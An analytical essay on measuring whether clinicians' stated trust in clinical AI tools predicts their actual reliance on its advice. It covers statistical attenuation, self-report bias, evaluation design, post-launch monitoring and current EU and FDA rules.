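Even a perfectly chosen question will seem to predict behaviour poorly if the study measures either one badly. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to chance. (This is a statistical term and has nothing to do with whether an AI is reliable.) Random error shrinks a correlation as follows:

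observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of reliance score)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the study will on average find

0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28

Questionnaires often reach 0.8. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of scales for measuring how people use generative AI, gives an example with a reliability of 0.84. Scores for actual reliance are usually worse because they come from few decisions. If a clinician's responses to any two cases correlate at only 0.1, the reliability of her average over k cases is 0.1k / (1 + 0.1(k − 1)). That gives:

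| Cases per clinician | Reliability of the reliance score | Observed correlation when the true one is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 24 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

The assumed value of 0.1 is realistic. In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, the correlation between accepting one piece of wrong advice and accepting the other was about 0.12 for radiologists and 0.13 for the other physicians, calculated from the shares who accepted both, one or neither.

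The same formula can estimate the true correlation from the observed one. The dermatologists' correlation of 0.24 between trust and accepted corrections came from about six cases each. Assuming reliabilities of 0.8 for trust and 0.4 for accepted corrections, the true correlation would be about 0.42. The sepsis correlation of −0.078 comes from single prescriptions, for which the assumed reliability is only 0.1, so the true correlation would be about 0.28 in magnitude. Sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly zero to 0.6. On these assumptions, the two experiments are compatible with the same moderate link between trust and reliance.

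Small samples make such a link easy to miss. A study needs nearly 100 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting an expected correlation of 0.28. With 20 clinicians, the chance is a little over 20%.

A narrow range of attitudes among participants also weakens the measured correlation between stated trust and reliance. If the clinicians in a study have attitudes only half as spread out as those of the whole profession, a true correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.28, even with perfect measures. The range could be this narrow if sceptics don't volunteer for experiments on AI.

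Random error can't explain every mismatch, because it weakens correlations without systematically raising or lowering averages. As a group, the doctors in the 2023 sepsis experiment rated the AI poorly but still changed their doses after seeing its advice. Measuring each doctor more precisely would not remove that mismatch, though it might show that the doctors with the lowest opinions of the AI changed their doses least.

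### Pooled research on automation

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments on other kinds of automation that measured both trust and dependence, the paper's word for reliance. The average correlation between the two across people was "quite low", and *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that it was not statistically significant. Making the automation more accurate raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence.

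Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people a colour-identification aid whose accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People's dependence on the aid rose and fell with its accuracy, but their trust did not differ between the two groups.

Other experiments have found strong links between trust and reliance. Pharmer and colleagues asked students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an imperfect automated adviser. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45 in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. The highest of these is strong by the usual standards of psychology and far above the dermatologists' 0.24, though Pharmer and colleagues call the correlations relatively low because most of the variation in compliance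 remains unexplained. Muir and Moray also found a high correlation, with operators using automation they trusted and doing the work by hand when they distrusted it.

Each student faced 40 scenarios, so their compliance scores were probably less noisy than most clinicians' reliance scores. The students also got a score after every scenario, which could have taught them when to trust the adviser. However, they rated their trust only at the end, so those who had often followed the adviser may have raised their ratings to match their behavior.

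The low pooled average is good evidence that researchers shouldn't use trust ratings in place of measuring behaviour. It is weaker evidence that trust has no effect, because noise weakens the relationship found in each study and averaging the studies doesn't correct for that. The average also comes from research on automation generally, and clinicians may behave differently.

### How to separate the explanations

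Fear of leaving a record can't be the main reason that radiologists followed wrong advice, because they mostly still followed it when no record was kept. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because some clinicians' reliance varied with their trust or with their view of the evidence. But the clinical data don't distinguish anchoring from a sensible compromise between the doctor's estimate and the tool's, since both would move a sceptical doctor's estimate part of the way towards the tool's. The data also don't show whether a doctor hasn't noticed the AI's influence or would rather not admit it.

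In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, a psychologist who studies radiologists, recommends experiments in which radiologists read the same cases under different AI workflows. If clinicians judged each case with and without advice, some weeks apart, researchers could measure the advice's influence without asking for an answer just before showing it. They would also need a group that judged the cases twice without advice, to measure how often clinicians change their answers anyway.

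Within such an experiment, researchers could vary several things at random:

| What researchers vary | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Whether the suggested dose comes from the AI or, as clinicians know, from an unrelated patient | If clinicians move towards the unrelated patient's dose, they are anchoring |
| Whether the evidence for the advice is one click away or takes several minutes to find | If sceptics reject more wrong advice when the evidence is close, the effort of checking was holding them back |
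| Whether the AI's advice stays in the patient's file | If clinicians follow advice more when it stays, they are protecting themselves |
| Whether clinicians report the AI's influence on them anonymously or to their head of department | If they admit more influence anonymously, they are protecting their image; if they underestimate it either way, they probably haven't noticed it |

Researchers could also ask each clinician to estimate the AI's influence on a typical colleague, and compare both estimates with the measured effects.

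If 100 clinicians each judged 40 cases twice, this would take 8,000 judgements from people whose time is expensive. Researchers could instead run the comparisons separately, starting with the one that uses a dose from an unrelated patient, which needs no working AI and no deception.

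## What surveys can and cannot establish about a clinical AI tool

A hospital choosing an AI tool is more likely to use a questionnaire, which costs almost nothing, than to collect 8,000 expert judgements. Researchers often settle for questionnaires too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 57 of which measured trust. Some of those 57 used more than one method; 41 used rating scales or similar self-reports, 19 used interviews and other qualitative methods, and 17 looked at behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI. Only six checked whether trust was higher when the AI was right.

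### Gains in trust and changes in behaviour

In 28 of the 57 studies, clinicians reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use AI. In 11, researchers observed changes in behaviour that the reviewers class as positive. A reader could conclude from these counts that AI tools improve clinicians' attitudes towards AI more often than they change what clinicians do.

The counts don't support that conclusion, because far fewer studies looked at behaviour than asked clinicians for their opinions. If all 11 studies that found a positive change in behaviour were among the 17 that looked at it, the rate for behaviour is 65%. The 28 for trust came from at least 41 opinion studies, a rate of at most 68%, so the two rates could be almost the same.

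The counts also can't show whether the clinicians who gained trust were the ones who changed their behaviour. That requires studies that measured both. The published totals of 41 and 17 add up to one more than the 57 studies, so at least one study must have measured both, though the true number is certainly higher. The reviewers conclude that this literature can't establish the size or even the direction of the gap between stated trust and reliance.

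The "positive" changes in behaviour include accepting more advice, overriding less of it and asking for fewer second opinions, which are improvements only when the AI is right. On the simulated intensive care ward, asking for a second opinion was one way physicians could have caught an unsafe dose.

### How well clinicians report their own practice

Health researchers debated whether to believe doctors' accounts of their own practice long before clinical AI. In *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999) found ten usable studies that measured how well clinicians followed guidelines both by asking them and by an independent method, such as medical records, prescriptions or actors posing as patients. In 87% of the 37 comparisons from these studies, clinicians reported following the guideline more often than the independent measure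 showed. The median overestimate was 27 percentage points, as if doctors said they offered a test to 80% of eligible patients and the records showed 53%.

Some of that difference may come from incomplete records, since doctors don't always write down that they examined a patient. But the overestimates also appeared when studies used prescription data or actors posing as patients, so incomplete records can't explain all of them. Adams and colleagues urged journals to stop publishing studies that measured adherence to guidelines by self-report alone.

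The 27-point figure for guidelines doesn't carry over to AI, and the direction of the error might not either. Clinicians are supposed to follow guidelines but make up their own minds about AI advice, so the flattering answers are that they follow the guidelines and that AI advice hardly affects them. If the same bias is at work, surveys will tend to understate reliance on AI. We would then expect few doctors to admit in a survey that AI sways them, whether or not it does.

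Surveys about a new tool usually ask clinicians what they intend to do rather than what they have done. *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour* (Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues, 2006) reviewed ten studies, covering 1,623 health professionals, that measured intention first and behaviour later. When clinicians reported their own behaviour, models based on intention accounted for 15 to 40% of the variation in behaviour. When researchers observed the behaviour or took it from records, the median correlation with intention was 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation.

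One of the ten studies used both self-reports and observation to measure hand-washing among 120 nurses, who had first stated how firmly they intended to follow the rules. Their intention had a correlation of 0.39 with how often they later said they washed their hands, but only 0.09 with how often observers saw them do it.

The median of 0.14 may be too pessimistic. In four of the five studies with observed or recorded behaviour, the question about intention did not clearly match the behaviour researchers measured, and a poor match weakens the correlation. Several of the studies were also small. Eccles and colleagues conclude that intention is a valid stand-in for behaviour when researchers are developing ways to change clinical practice. That seems too generous to me given the hand-washing result, though in one study intention predicted fairly well which drugs doctors prescribed.

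Research on clinicians' intentions often uses self-reports to measure behaviour as well as intention. Another review, *What are health professionals' intentions toward using research and products of research*, covers some of the same studies. Nine of the studies in that review compared intention with behaviour, and seven of those relied on participants' own reports of their behaviour.

Self-reports are more accurate when the question is specific and asked straight after the event. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) found the evidence on clinicians' self-reports inconclusive overall, but one study it reviewed was encouraging. Researchers filmed 63 primary care physicians treating patients with chronic lung disease and asked the physicians at the end of each visit which drugs they had prescribed. Agreement with the video, on a scale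 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for the physicians' answers, 0.54 for the medical records and 0.50 for the patients' answers.

Records can also be unreliable. In another of the studies, doctors' notes mentioned a question about smoking in only 31% of the consultations where audio recordings showed that one was asked.

A hospital could therefore learn more by asking "Did the advice change this dose?" right after a decision than by asking in June how staff have found the tool since January. Even then, a doctor has to know why she chose the dose to report the AI's influence, whereas the physicians in the lung study only had to remember what they had prescribed.

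### A thousand cases and one trust score

Suppose three hospitals each use the same diagnostic tool for 1,000 patients. At each hospital, the AI is wrong about 100 patients, and the doctors would have been right about 60 of those without it. The doctors' RSR is the share of those 60 correct answers that they keep when the AI contradicts them.

The table gives each hospital one of the RSRs from the CORA experiment, which were 0.65 for all the physicians' decisions and 0.92 or 0.35 depending on how they judged the citations. It also assumes that doctors rate their trust in every piece of advice, giving 2 out of 5 when they reject wrong advice in any of the 60 cases and 4 otherwise.

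| RSR | Right answers kept | Right answers lost | Average trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 55 | 5 | 3.89 |
| 0.65 | 39 | 21 | 3.92 |
| 0.35 | 21 | 39 | 3.96 |

Doctors at the third hospital lose about eight times as many right answers as those at the first, but the two groups' average trust scores differ by only 0.07 points. A small difference in the doctors' mood could easily erase or reverse that gap, so the same average could occur with any of the three rates of loss. The average changes so little because the 60 cases that matter are only 6% of the total. In this example, high trust is also a bad sign, because doctors who miss more of the AI's errors have less to complain about and so report more trust.

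Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Suppose the doctors would have been wrong about 200 of the 900 patients the AI gets right, and that they accept 64% of those corrections, as the CORA physicians did. Each hospital gains 128 right answers from these corrections. Their totals rise from 760 without the AI to 883, 867 and 849 with it, so all three could truthfully report that the tool made their doctors more accurate.

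The third hospital's doctors are still better off with the tool than without it. But it is worth finding out which patients the 39 lost answers belong to, because losing 39 melanoma diagnoses is much worse than losing 39 diagnoses of a harmless rash.

### The case for asking about trust

The best argument for trust ratings is that they sometimes predict reliance. They did among the dermatologists Küper and colleagues tested and the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments. Jackson and colleagues go further, concluding from their review that clinicians' attitudes towards AI consistently predict whether they accept its recommendations. They found this pattern in 10 of 11 studies.

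That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the 11 studies measured clinicians' trust in AI. The review describes results for three of those four, and one found no link between trust and acceptance. Four other studies measured clinicians' confidence in their own ability rather than their opinion of the tool. The remaining three inferred attitudes from whether clinicians accepted advice more readily when they thought a human had given it. It's circular to say that an attitude inferred from acceptance predicts acceptance. One of these three is the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, in which the AI label made no significant difference to diagnoses.

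A real but modest correlation is also a poor predictor of how any one clinician will behave. Among the dermatologists, the correlation between trust and accepting needed corrections was 0.24. If both scores follow a bell curve, a dermatologist with above-average trust has about a 58% chance of also being above average in accepting corrections, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With the noise-corrected estimate of 0.42, the chance rises only to 64%.

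A correlation between trust and reliance can show whether doctors who report more trust also tend to rely more on the AI, but not how much they rely on it. If every doctor in a hospital gave up 20 more right answers in every hundred to follow the AI, the correlation could stay the same. There is no general way to convert a trust score of 4 into an RSR, so a hospital would have to measure both to learn how they relate among its own doctors.

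A hospital could use quick trust ratings to decide when to re-examine a clinical AI tool. A sharp drop in trust after a software update would be worth investigating, though it wouldn't prove that the update had made the tool worse. In some of the studies that *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* draws on, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the AI was still performing as well as expected.

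### What to ask staff

Surveys are a good way to find out things that only the staff know. Before launch, there are no usage logs, but a questionnaire can at least show if most of a department does not want to open the tool. The hand-washing study is a reason to discount enthusiastic answers. Once the tool is running, the hospital can count who opens it.

Workload is a better subject for surveys. Clinicians may have to check the AI's output, deal with false alarms, settle disagreements, write down their reasons and explain the software to patients. This work may not show up in a log of how fast patients move through the clinic. In one long observational study in the 2026 review, specialists who check the coding of medical records described the software's output as a "rough draft" that they continued to correct, taking responsibility for the result themselves. A manager who counted only finished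 records might have credited the software with their corrections.

Complaints and reasons for rejecting advice are useful too. The Mayo pharmacists objected that the vancomycin tool could miss changes in kidney function, a possible fault that a count of their refusals could not have revealed. A clinician's stated reason may not be her real one, but a claim about missing kidney data can be checked either way.

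### A better evaluation, step by step

To evaluate reliance, researchers must compare decisions with known correct answers. Biopsies or follow-up can provide these for some diagnoses. For treatment choices, an expert panel can score the options in advance, as one did for the 2026 sepsis experiment with 228 physicians, but panels are expensive and their members disagree. Cases on which the panel splits are better left out of counts of over-reliance.

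Clinicians then judge each simulated case alone and record a first answer. Evaluators need this answer to calculate RSR, but committing to it may change how clinicians use the advice. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. If the real tool will show its advice immediately, evaluators could randomly assign some clinicians to see the advice first and check whether their final decisions differ from the others'.

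Next, the clinicians see the advice and record a final answer, while a comparison group reconsiders the same cases without advice. The comparison group adds to the cost, but without it researchers would count changes that clinicians would have made anyway as reliance on the advice.

Evaluators need to include some wrong advice. They can do this in a simulation, where no patient can receive the wrong treatment, and tell the participants about the errors afterwards. Mistakes the tool has made on past patients work better than invented ones, which can be too easy to catch, such as an absurd dose.

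The number of errors is an awkward compromise. Suppose that 50 clinicians judge 20 cases each, and would be right unaided in 60% of the cases where the AI is wrong:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Usable cases for RSR | Margin of error around an RSR of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | ±12 percentage points |
| 30% | 180 | ±7 percentage points |

The real margins would be wider, because one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other. Seeding more errors would give a more precise estimate, but clinicians who notice that the tool is wrong a third of the time will probably become warier of it than they would be on the ward. Either way, the 1,000 judgements would take about 83 hours of clinicians' time at five minutes each, not counting the comparison group.

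Clinicians should also rate their trust in each piece of advice, so that evaluators can count how often they follow advice they rated poorly. This is the cheapest step and the only one that directly tests whether clinicians follow advice they distrust. Clinicians who rate the advice after giving their final answer may choose a rating that justifies the answer, while those who rate it before may become more critical than usual. Evaluators could randomise the order, or leave out the ratings for some participants to see whether rating changes their decisions.

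### Watching the logs after launch

A simulation can't reproduce the conditions of a night shift, and clinicians' habits may change over months of use. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians' decisions over time. Hospitals therefore need to keep monitoring how clinicians use a tool after its launch. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) suggests tracking how often clinicians agree with wrong advice, how often they override the tool, how long they spend checking it and how many of its outputs go unresolved.

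Override rates are the easiest of these to collect and to misread. Two wards could each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each override 100. Doctors on one ward might override exactly the 100 wrong ones, while doctors on the other override 100 correct ones and accept every error. Both wards would have a 10% override rate, and telling them apart would require knowing which recommendations were wrong.

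Expert reviewers can judge whether the AI's advice was right, but they have to look at accepted advice as well as rejected advice. A hospital that reviews only the overrides will miss the errors its doctors failed to catch. Reviewing a random sample of all the advice would avoid this, though reviewers would have to read many uneventful cases. If 10% of the advice is wrong, a sample of 200 cases will contain about 20 errors. Checking times are also ambiguous, because a doctor who spends five seconds on a recommendation may have spotted the problem at once or may not have looked.

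Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an analysis of 1,469 visits at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics where clinicians had advice from a language model. Reviewers judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of the visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. That share is worrying, and a satisfaction survey would not have revealed it. However, it does not measure reliance, because some clinicians may have been planning to do the same thing anyway.

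It also doesn't measure harm to patients. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in the rate of treatment failure within 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. An average across thousands of patients could hide a few serious harms or offsetting benefits, but the trial is a reason not to count every bad recommendation in the notes as an injury.

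Waiting for accident reports is no substitute for this kind of review. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm. Nobody knows how many times clinicians used those devices without incident, so the reports can't show how often incidents occur. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also acknowledge that their own proposed safeguards still need testing and that there is little evidence so far that these reduce harm.

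### What the rules ask for

As of late 2026, the main rules and guidelines leave most of this to the people who build, buy and study the tools.

The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. They apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Legislators postponed the dates partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. It is therefore unclear how a maker will need to show that oversight is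 effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, does not require data on how often people follow wrong output. On automation bias, it requires makers only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a questionnaire can measure awareness quite well. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that makers may treat adding a notice as enough to meet this duty. They argue that courts and companies should read it as requiring measures that reduce the bias, and that the standards should refer to current research on how people use AI.

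Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty to enable awareness falls on the maker, while the hospital controls workload, staffing and training, which can all contribute to over-reliance. The duty would also be hard to enforce. One bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, and proving it across many decisions requires knowing what the right decisions were. Hospitals face the same problem with override rates.

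The US FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support addresses whether clinicians can review a recommendation, not how often they do. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices encouraged makers to plan how they would track a device's performance after launch. FDA guidance is generally not binding. The agency has also published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, one of these principles focuses on the performance of the clinician and the AI together. None of these documents sets a general requirement to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

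DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early trials of AI decision support in real care, comes closest to calling for behavioural data. It recommends that researchers report how far users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice and, where applicable, when that advice changed their minds. But it governs how researchers write up a study and doesn't oblige a maker or a hospital to run one. If a trial never recorded clinicians' answers before they saw the AI's advice, researchers could report agreement in full but have very little to report about changes of mind.
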